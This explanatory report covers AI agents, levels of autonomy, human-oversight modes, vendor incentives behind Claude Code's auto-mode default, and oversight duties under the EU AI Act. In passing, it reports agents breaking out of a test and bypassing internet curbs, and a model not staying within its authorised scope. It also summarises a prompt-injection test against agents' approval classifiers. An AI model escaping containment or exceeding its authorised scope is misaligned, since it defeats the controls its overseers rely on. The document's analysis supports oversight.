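# Autonomous AI Agents and Human Oversight Requirements

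## What AI agents, autonomy and human oversight are

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, in pursuit of a goal. Organisations want agents largely because they can finish work unattended. Lawmakers and regulators want people to remain able to understand, correct and stop AI systems, and in some fields they require it. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions. Whoever deploys an agent under such rules has to decide how much it may do alone and who monitors it.

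The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI's is about the result ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's is about whether the language model directs its own steps and use of tools. A system that only calls a tool and one that pursues an objective over many steps can both be called agents, so a buyer learns little from the label. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but Browne, Capel and colleagues (2026) argue that they meet its definition of an AI system in *Double Agents*, a paper for CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations.

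### How an agent works

A retailer might want an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent would be built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a given text appropriately. On its own, the model can only produce text. It becomes an agent when developers add tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call (to look up an order, send an email or pay a customer), and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model.

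Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The software around the model passes it her message, the retailer's refund policy and a list of the available tools. The model asks the software to look up her order, and the software adds the result to the model's input. Once the model has the price and the delivery date, it requests a £35 refund to her card. The software makes the payment and returns a confirmation. The model then writes her a short note, and the loop ends. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) quotes a shorter description from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

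In this example, the model can act on the bank account only by sending requests to the software around it, which carries out each request, refuses it, or holds it at an approval step until a person agrees. The model chooses each step based on the last result instead of following a sequence written in advance, so it may handle the next complaint differently. Browne and colleagues argue that this makes supervision difficult, because an agent may turn to a completely new tool that looks more efficient, leaving a reviewer with no fixed picture of normal behaviour to judge it against.

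A decision-support system, by contrast, only gives advice. It scores a loan application or ranks candidates, and a person decides whether to act on the output. That person can catch a wrong score before it affects the customer, whereas an agent's mistake takes effect directly.

In practice the border is less clear. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's rating. Where staff rely that heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and to arrange oversight accordingly.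 The EDPS offers this as practical advice and disclaims any legal interpretation, but under that advice a retailer can't avoid the question of oversight by calling its agent's output a suggestion.

### Autonomy as a capability and as a setting

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or directing it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's capabilities, so it doesn't simply grow as models improve. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak agent that does a simple, well-defined job all day without asking anyone has high autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background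 has little agency but high autonomy.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a slightly different account, in which autonomy emerges in use from the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user chooses to supervise. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people still grant agents less autonomy than the models could handle. The two accounts are broadly compatible if the developer sets the range of autonomy and the deployer picks a point within it. For someone judging a deployment, the settings that staff actually use therefore matter as much as the vendor's description of the product.

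An agent's capability still limits how much autonomy it is sensible to give it. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that people get fewer chances to catch errors as autonomy rises, so an agent's scope has to narrow to what it can do reliably by itself. They support this with reasoning and two worked examples from the public sector. They assume no exact relationship between autonomy and scope, and I would be wary of anyone who claimed to have one.

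### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and carmakers and regulators use the SAE levels for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues based their scale for agents on the role the person plays. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, also uses their scale. In the table's holiday example, the same agent with the same tools could work at any of the five levels.

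| Level | Person's role | How the work divides | Booking a family holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A parent searches for flights and asks the agent to summarise hotel reviews |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks; the person can edit or take over at any point | The parent picks flights while the agent compares hotels in a shared plan |
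| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences; the person steers by giving feedback | The agent drafts an itinerary, asks "beach or city?" and revises it |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | The agent chooses everything and asks only before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the person can read the log and switch it off | The tickets arrive by email |

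At level 3, the agent asks a consultant an open question early on, while at level 4 it asks an approver a yes-or-no question about a choice it has already made. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve requests without proper review, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are serious enough to ask about. A deployer can reduce the second problem by listing those actions in advance.

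"Level 5" covers different arrangements. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an emergency off switch. Safin and Balta, who adapted the scale for regulated work, let the observer intervene and review exceptions the system flags. A deployer who reads "level 5" in a vendor's documents should ask which arrangement the system uses. The scale also does not measure the stakes, so an agent that reorders stationery and one that dismisses employees could both be level 4.

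### Human oversight and its modes

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, correct, override or stop an AI system. A person's presence doesn't guarantee any of that. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS lists four necessary conditions for effective oversight: the system must give the overseer a means of intervening, and the overseer must have the relevant information, the authority to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how many cases she clears in a day, for example, may not meet the last condition.

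Policy documents commonly distinguish three modes of oversight, which a European Commission expert group set out in its 2019 ethics guidelines. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, explains them with public-sector and banking examples. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. For example, software drafts a decision on a benefits claim, and an official checks and signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in, as when a bank's software blocks suspicious transactions and an analyst can reverse the block. A human in command decides what the system is for, what its limits are and when to suspend it, and may also decide not to use AI at all for a given job.

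The same agent can combine these modes, with a human in the loop for large payments and on the loop for small ones. An approver at level 4 is in the loop only for actions that wait for approval. Someone should be in command of every agent, whatever its level on the scale. Most of what an organisation writes down about its agents comes from being in command: named owners, permission limits, approval rules, records and stop procedures. Together these make up its oversight structure.

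These terms are imprecise. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the expert group's "human in the loop" as human intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which is far broader than approving an action. A contract that promises a human in the loop should therefore specify who approves which actions, and when.

### Who controls what

A deployed agent usually involves three parties. A model developer trains the language model, a product maker adds the tools, loop and user interface and sells the result, and a deployer uses the agent in its own work. EU law uses the terms "provider" and "deployer". The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market, which for the retailer's refund agent would normally be the product maker. One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and sells Claude Code, which its own staff also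 use.

Each party controls a different part of oversight. The model developer can train the model to stop and ask when a request is unclear, as Anthropic does with Claude. The product maker decides whether there is an approval prompt, a readable log and a stop button. Only the deployer can decide which accounts the agent may reach, who watches it, and whether that person has enough time to do it. The model developer can't easily check what the other two do. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which of the requests from a customer's software belong to the same session, and human review may happen downstream, where Anthropic can't see it.

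### Where autonomy and oversight might collide

Autonomy and oversight conflict because an agent saves labour by acting unattended, while overseeing it takes labour. Browne and colleagues argue that developers are designing agents that could make numerous small decisions a minute, and that if an agent does ten times as much work as a person, no human overseer can keep track of it all. They still insist that agents must stay under real human control, but concede that mature structures for this don't yet exist. They base their argument on how agents work and present no measurements of overseers at work.

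Anthropic disagrees, arguing that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, and its strongest evidence comes from programming.

Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Say the retailer gets N refund requests a day and a person needs h minutes to handle one. The agent handles them all, a person reviews a share p of them at r minutes each, and somebody spends w minutes a day watching the system. The labour saved is then

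N × (h − p × r) − w minutes a day.

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day and staff spend four minutes on each, or about 67 hours in total. If an AI agent handles the refunds but a person spends three minutes checking each one, the retailer saves only about 17 hours. If only the largest 5% wait for approval and one employee monitors the rest for a full eight-hour day, it saves about 56. Whatever the numbers, autonomy and oversight conflict when a person must attend to each action, and they conflict most when checking an action takes nearly as long as doing it. Approving each refund with a five-second click would also save nearly all the labour, but it would provide little oversight. These calculations also don't show whether the employee monitoring the refunds would notice a run of bad ones in time.

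The retailer also wants a second agent, which would read applications for shop jobs, invite some applicants to interview and reject the others. Like the refund agent, it would read a file, apply a policy and send a message, but its mistakes could be harder to undo. Refunds are mostly small, and the retailer can hold one as a pending record until somebody confirms it. Getting the money back after payment is harder, and Safin and Balta put payments in their top band of agency, among the actions that are costly to undo. A wrongly rejected applicant may never learn of the mistake, and by the time anyone finds it the job may have gone to someone else. That makes the rejection irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it at reasonable cost. Hiring is also on the AI Act's high-risk list.

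Checking the agent's work is also harder here than in software. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code and see whether it works, while in other fields verifying a result may take the same expertise as producing it. To know whether the agent turned away the right people, a recruiter has to read their applications, which is the work the retailer hoped to avoid. She could read a sample, or the retailer could let the agent issue invitations and leave every rejection to her.

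## Judging whether commercial incentives push products towards autonomy

A retailer would pay more for a hiring agent if its recruiter no longer had to read the rejected applications. Companies that sell agents therefore have a financial reason to make them work unattended. It is harder to show that this incentive has changed the products, because users' dislike of interruptions or better models' reduced need for help could have had the same effect.

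Most of the usable evidence concerns Claude Code. Anthropic has published data on how people use it, and has since changed how much it does without asking permission. Anthropic profits from the product, so its explanations need checking against its data.

### What vendors earn from unattended work

The labour an agent saves limits what a buyer will pay for it. At a staff cost of £15 an hour, the refund agent saves 17 hours a day, worth about £250, when people check every refund, and 56 hours, worth about £840, when only the largest 5% wait for approval. A vendor that persuades the retailer to check less could therefore charge over three times as much for the same software.

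The strength of this incentive depends on what the vendor charges for. Many vendors of language models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, an agent that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 every hour costs the customer $3 an hour. If it runs from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., Anthropic earns $21. If it stops at an approval prompt after ten minutes and waits until morning, Anthropic earns 50 cents. Some of the remaining work would still happen the next day, so part of the difference is delayed revenue.

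I made up the token counts, but the hours are real. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, described such a night to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site. In the morning he had three pull requests (proposed code changes) for colleagues to review.

A flat subscription instead gives the vendor a reason to limit autonomous work, since each extra hour costs it money and brings in no revenue. pricci1 (2026), in the unofficial commentary *Claude Code Digest*, used this to explain why Anthropic at first kept its automatic approval mode off the flat-rate Pro plan, inferring the motive from which plans had the feature. Anthropic gave Pro subscribers the mode in August 2026, so the cost had either fallen or been outweighed by something else.

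Subscribers on flat-rate plans can also end up paying more for heavier use. Anthropic limits how much Pro and Max subscribers can use in each five-hour window, and in October it added a "Get more usage" link to the notice some of them see when they reach the limit. An agent that works unattended reaches the limit sooner, and some customers will pay to continue.

Payment by outcome creates the strongest incentive against human review. If a vendor charges a retailer 80p for each refund that its agent closes without staff, it earns £760 on 1,000 requests when 5% go to a person and £560 when 30% do. The vendor designs the rules for when the agent refers a request to a person, so the contract rewards it for making fewer referrals. The retailer could remove most of that reward by paying the same fee for cases the agent rightly refers, and by making the vendor repay the fee when a refund turns out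 to be wrong.

Buyers also add to the pressure for autonomy. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. A firm that has paid for agents and sees no profit may consider cutting the staff who check them, because their wages are the easiest remaining cost to cut, or it may stop buying agents. McKinsey's figures don't show which response is more common, but they suggest that firms are expanding their use of agents based more on expected returns than on proven ones.

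### How people used Claude Code when it still asked first

When Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy in February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Because users had to choose to give it more autonomy, the study is better evidence of what they want than data collected after the default changed.

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions and measured "turns", each running from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Other companies' agents use Claude through its API, where Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of these. Its researchers could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude labelled the calls for risk, autonomy and human involvement, and the researchers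 checked the labels against internal data where they could.

Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Users also approved fewer actions by hand as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

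However, people who reached 750 sessions were unusual. Anthropic's chart covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so those users had averaged about five sessions a day by the time the study appeared. Someone who distrusted the product would probably have used it less. The rise therefore mixes people who came to trust the product more with people who already trusted it and kept using it, and the chart doesn't separate them.

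The median turn was much shorter, at about 45 seconds, and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The longest turns also became shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because its user base doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in a more varied group, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Both explanations are plausible, but changes in users and projects could then also explain why the longest turns grew during the autumn.

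Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but users who have switched off approval prompts can only object by interrupting while the agent is working, so some interruptions probably replace refusals they would once have given at a prompt. Not every interruption is oversight, either. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

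Among the API tool calls Anthropic studied, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". This counts any apparent human involvement, a much looser standard than approval of the action itself. Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound because its manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so human involvement was least common where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

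Nearly half of the API calls came from software engineering. Customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few per cent, so the study is weak evidence about refund agents and even weaker evidence about hiring agents.

Anthropic used the same data to test whether better models explained the longer turns. Turn length rose smoothly, without jumping at each new release, so Anthropic concluded that capability wasn't the only cause. The test is rough because users adopt new models at different times and Anthropic improves the product daily. Records from Anthropic's own staff give more support to better technology as the explanation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

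Use has since become heavier. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026, and put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. It also reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

The strongest sign that users want fewer permission prompts came in August, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). According to the announcement, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the product not to ask again about shell commands. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written their own rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of those rules allowed either any command or programming-language interpreters, which can run almost anything.

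Users may have objected to the prompts more than to the supervision. The same announcement reports that they rejected only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They apparently reviewed the work when the question was worth their time, so some of the demand for autonomy may come from how the vendor chose to ask for approval.

### The change of default in August 2026

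Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement from March 2026, called the existing default "purposefully conservative" and noted that it didn't let users start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, checks actions before they run and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to asking for approval. For most actions, the user moves from approving each one (in the loop) to supervising (on the loop), and a user who walks away isn't really supervising.

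Anthropic said it built Claude Code's auto mode because of approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%.

Auto mode began as an option and became the default for nearly everyone within about six months. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could opt in from early June, and by 11 July they no longer had to opt in, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026). The later dates in the table come from the August announcement and Anthropic's changelog.

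| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| March | Auto mode launches as an optional preview for Team plans |
| June | Customers on the three large clouds can opt in |
| July | Auto mode becomes available to them without opting in |
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions on the large clouds start in auto mode, unless the customer has set another mode |
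| 28 September | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider start in auto mode, unless the customer has set another mode |
| 16 October | Some scripted sessions go back to starting in manual mode |
| Late October | Auto mode starts to become the default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

In August Anthropic left Enterprise, API and cloud customers on manual approval to give administrators "time to review the change". About six weeks after the first change, Anthropic changed the default for Enterprise customers too, so the delay was not lasting restraint towards large customers.

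Administrators kept control. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, an organisation can set the mode in which its terminal sessions start, but staff can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator also disables it. A retailer that wants to require manual approval therefore needs both settings.

Anthropic defended the new default on safety grounds, chiefly with a test in which the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than paid testers did. It also made a commercial case in the same announcement, reporting that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise adopters ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic describes no adjustment for differences between those users and others, and developers who already produce more may be quicker to adopt a new mode. More pull requests also mean more code to review, and the figure doesn't measure whether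 the extra code was useful.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase comes from the change itself, because when a product stops asking for approval, the gaps between interruptions get longer even if the agent does the same work.

Anthropic also gave up some revenue to make the change. It stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's tokens in August. According to dsebastien's personal blog, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, it did the same for Enterprise, API and cloud customers on 19 September, six days before the default changed for cloud customers and nine days before it changed for the rest. The free classifier doesn't reveal the motive, because a company would do this if it expected to earn more from longer runs, or if it believed auto mode was safer and didn't want the price to put people off.

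Anthropic also changed its advice about where to use the mode. In March it recommended isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. By late September its documentation did not list any isolation as necessary, though it described a sandbox as useful extra protection. Anthropic spent several months testing in between, so new evidence may explain the change. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

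The customers whom Vorwerck interviewed wanted fewer prompts for harmless steps, but they still wanted a person to decide the serious ones. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had started building his own version, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a colleague through Slack. At Gusto, a software company, an engineer returns to checking each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, a platform manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so their exceptions are stronger evidence than their praise.

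In *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, Ganglani (2026), a developer who runs his own system of seven agents, argues that the new default loosened teams' safety settings without anyone signing off on it. Anthropic announced the August change publicly, and Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default starts a session in auto mode. But the September change for every plan appears in the changelog as one line among dozens, and a notice to a developer doesn't necessarily reach whoever is responsible for the organisation's oversight. Ganglani doesn't measure how many teams missed the change, but his practical point still holds, because an organisation that never set a mode had effectively let its vendor choose one, and an update could change it.

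### Competition between vendors

If two vendors sell similar agents and only one stops to ask for approval, the other will look faster in a trial. Asking can prevent accidents, but a buyer may never notice the ones that didn't happen. Each vendor could then cut its approval prompts for fear of losing customers, even if every vendor would rather keep them. This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic doesn't give competition as a reason for its change, and vendors having the same default wouldn't prove that competition caused it.

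OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is the closest comparison. In its Auto-review mode, an automatic check takes over approvals, as it does in auto mode. Its Full Access mode is equivalent to Claude Code's "bypassPermissions", which runs nearly everything without checks. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists further features for unattended work in both products, including schedules and background sessions in Claude Code, and Automations and cloud threads in Codex. He describes the extreme of unattended work as "management by exception", where a person steps in only when something fails.

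The two products therefore offer similar choices, but that doesn't show which mode a new user starts in. The starting mode matters most for people who never open the settings. Buyers comparing agents should ask each vendor what the starting mode is on the plan they intend to buy, and whether an update can change it.

Competition can also improve the automatic check. Alongside its new default, Anthropic published results from a comparison it had paid Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, to run. The firm tried 72 attacks, ten times each, that hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review. Still, a vendor that advertises this result has a reason to keep its classifier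 strong, but much less reason to keep a person approving each action, since customers are paying to avoid that step.

### When developers held back

Money does not always favour more autonomy, as developers showed by slowing down in 2026. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken out of a test. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported a wider pause in September. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

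Anthropic also held back, saying in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These decisions cost money, including the sales OpenAI had planned for the release it shelved. They are evidence that safety concerns can outweigh a commercial deadline. But they came after agents had already gone beyond their limits, when continuing would also have hurt the companies. They also concerned the training, testing and release of the most capable models, not how much products already on sale do without asking. A company can be cautious about its next model while giving its current one more autonomy. Anthropic, for example, announced its pause on 31 August, after making auto mode the default for subscribers and before making it the default for everyone else.

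Smaller product changes also go in both directions. On 29 September Anthropic moved some scripted sessions, which run without a person at the keyboard, to auto mode, and in October it returned some to manual mode. In early November it made Claude Code ask before sending a user's account email address to the network. Days later it raised from 10 to 20 the number of messages that a session in its desktop app can send to the user's other sessions before it waits for the user to type.

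### Telling the causes apart

Better models, user demand and commercial pressure could each explain growing autonomy, but they would produce different patterns. If better models were the main cause, the same people would let agents run longer soon after each release, with no change in settings. Anthropic's smooth curve of run times is weak evidence against this, and the falling number of interventions by its staff is weak evidence for it. If user demand were the main cause, users would choose autonomy even when the product required approvals by default, as a large minority of developers did. If commercial pressure were the main cause, vendors would give agents more autonomy than customers had chosen.

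The September change looks most like the last of these. Enterprise administrators could already make auto mode the default for their own organisations. The share who did so before 28 September would show how much they wanted it, but the August announcement does not include that figure. Anthropic also offered subscribers who had set another default a one-time choice to switch, and the share who accepted would show demand equally well.

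Anthropic has the data for a much better test, because it changed the default for different customers at different times. Pro, Max and Team users moved on 14 August and most others about six weeks later. Comparing the two groups before and after each date would show how the default affected output, spending on tokens and harmful actions. Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier six to nine days before each change, which might help separate the effect of the price from that of the default. The groups differ, since Enterprise customers are unlike hobbyists on Pro plans, but the comparison would still be better than counting pull requests among people who chose the mode.

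Outsiders could do part of this work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* joins Claude Code usage records to GitHub productivity measures, the kind of data the test needs. Organisations that deploy Claude Code can also count from their own records how often the classifier and their own permission rules each made a decision, because the logs have distinguished the two since mid-October.

Until someone runs such a test, the fairest conclusion is that commercial incentives probably contributed to the move towards autonomy in coding agents, by an unknown amount. Many developers also wanted more autonomy, so the change met little resistance. Commercial incentives alone can't explain the move, since users were already skipping the checks in a quarter of sessions while Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

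Customer demand is a much weaker defence of autonomy outside programming. A developer who turns off approval prompts may lose her own files, so she has some reason to be careful. A job applicant can't change the settings on a retailer's hiring agent. If the agent wrongly rejects her, the vendor still gets its fee and the retailer still saves time, and neither faces consequences for the mistake unless a law or court imposes them.

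## Working out which oversight duties apply to an agent

If an AI agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, which law protects her depends on what the agent did and where. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes in other systems and the people whose rights those actions affect. The agent's internal design matters much less, since most agents share the same one.

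An organisation can work out its duties in four steps. It lists what the agent decides or does, identifies whom each action affects, finds out where those people are, and checks whether it is the agent's provider or only its deployer. Then it can look at the human oversight each law requires. The laws differ a good deal. For example, having a recruiter check every decision can put an agent outside the scope of one law without changing how another applies.

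### What the agent does and whom it affects

Nannini and colleagues describe a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's "foundational compliance task". The deployer needs the same inventory because it chooses which accounts to connect. The inventory should cover everything the agent can do, including things nobody has asked it to do yet.

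The list for the retailer's refund agent would include refusing refunds as well as paying them. If the agent also labels some customers as likely fraudsters, the label needs its own entry, because it could affect every later claim those customers make. The hiring agent's list would include ranking applicants and booking interview slots as well as inviting and rejecting people. EU law treats a booking and a rejection very differently, even though both appear in a log as an email to an applicant.

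Whether an agent is high-risk can also depend on whom it assesses. Under the EU's draft guidance, an agent that assesses the creditworthiness of a shopper who wants to pay for a sofa in instalments is high-risk, but one that assesses only a company's creditworthiness is not.

### Where those people are, and the organisation's role

Suppose the retailer is British, keeps its servers in Britain, and also has shops in Dublin, Los Angeles and Denver. EU law still applies to the Dublin vacancies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the AI Act covers providers, wherever they are based, that put systems on the EU market, as well as systems whose output is used in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to the Dublin shop, and Britain has its own version. California and Colorado protect their residents under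 state law. One hiring agent can therefore fall under five sets of rules.

The retailer is a deployer if it buys a finished hiring agent and uses it as sold. If it builds the agent itself on another company's language model and uses it under its own name, it is also the provider and has a much longer list of duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act.

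Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer can also become a provider without writing any software. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer buys a general office agent whose vendor clearly rules out recruitment, and a manager in Dublin sets it to sift applications, the retailer has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor will not have done the work that Article 14 requires.

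### When an agent is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act does not name agents, but they fall under its definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that this definition and the one for general-purpose models are enough to cover agents, though it describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary.

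Most agents are not high-risk. An AI system enters that class in one of two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs third-party safety assessment under EU product law. Otherwise its intended use has to appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
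- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and elections

The duties for Annex III systems apply from December 2027. Annex III lists specific uses, so an agent isn't high-risk merely because an HR department runs it.

"Intended" refers to what the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. This matters for agents because vendors often present them as able to do anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system marketed for general use as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales examples show the agent choosing between job candidates.

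#### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, an improvement to work a person has already finished, a check for patterns in past human decisions, or preparation for an assessment. The provider judges this for itself, under the supervision of national authorities. The Commission's draft reads the exemptions narrowly, and the Commission gives examples from recruitment:

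| Task | Position in the draft guidance |
|---|---|
| Proposing interview times from people's calendars | Exempt |
| Sending an email to confirm that an application arrived | Exempt |
| Organising the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Confirming a professional qualification against an official register | Exempt |
| Scoring written answers to decide who gets an interview | High-risk |
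| Ranking candidates, even if recruiters can override the ranking | High-risk |

The distinction depends on whether the output evaluates the person. The Commission would allow software to file documents into fixed folders, but not to label them "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessor. A specific recommendation about a case also doesn't count as preparation. A system can't use any of the four exemptions if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or likely performance at work. The retailer's agent estimates how well each applicant would do in a shop, so it is profiling them.

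Splitting the agent into one that extracts facts from CVs, one that scores them and one that writes the emails wouldn't let the retailer exempt the first and third as clerical. The Commission's draft assesses such arrangements as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it names agentic systems as a case where this applies. A clerical component can still be exempt if it is separable and doesn't feed the decision. An interview scheduler that receives only the names of people already chosen would probably qualify.

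#### Why a human sign-off doesn't change the class

Under the Commission's draft, adding an "approve" button does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's purpose and human involvement doesn't change that purpose. A tool for ranking job applicants has the same purpose even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Under the draft, human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, for example because it merely tidies up an assessment that a person has completed.

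This reading fits the structure of the Act. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight removed a system from the high-risk class, a system that complied with the article would no longer be subject to it.

The guidelines are not binding, however, and the Commission published them as a draft for consultation until 23 July 2026. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 6(3) exempts systems on the basis that they don't "materially influence" decisions, and a vendor could argue in court that thorough human review prevents such influence. Building a product on that argument would be risky, particularly if the system profiles people.

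### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, dated 27 July 2026, has the same wording that lawmakers adopted in 2024.

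Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each ability to a recruiter who oversees the retailer's hiring agent.

| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | For the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the agent handles foreign qualifications badly, and can see if it suddenly rejects far more people |
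| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | She knows that a confident summary of a CV can be wrong, and that she is more likely to agree with it late in the day |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "72" means a probability, a rank or a count of matched keywords |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
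| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt it without leaving half the applicants with contradictory emails |

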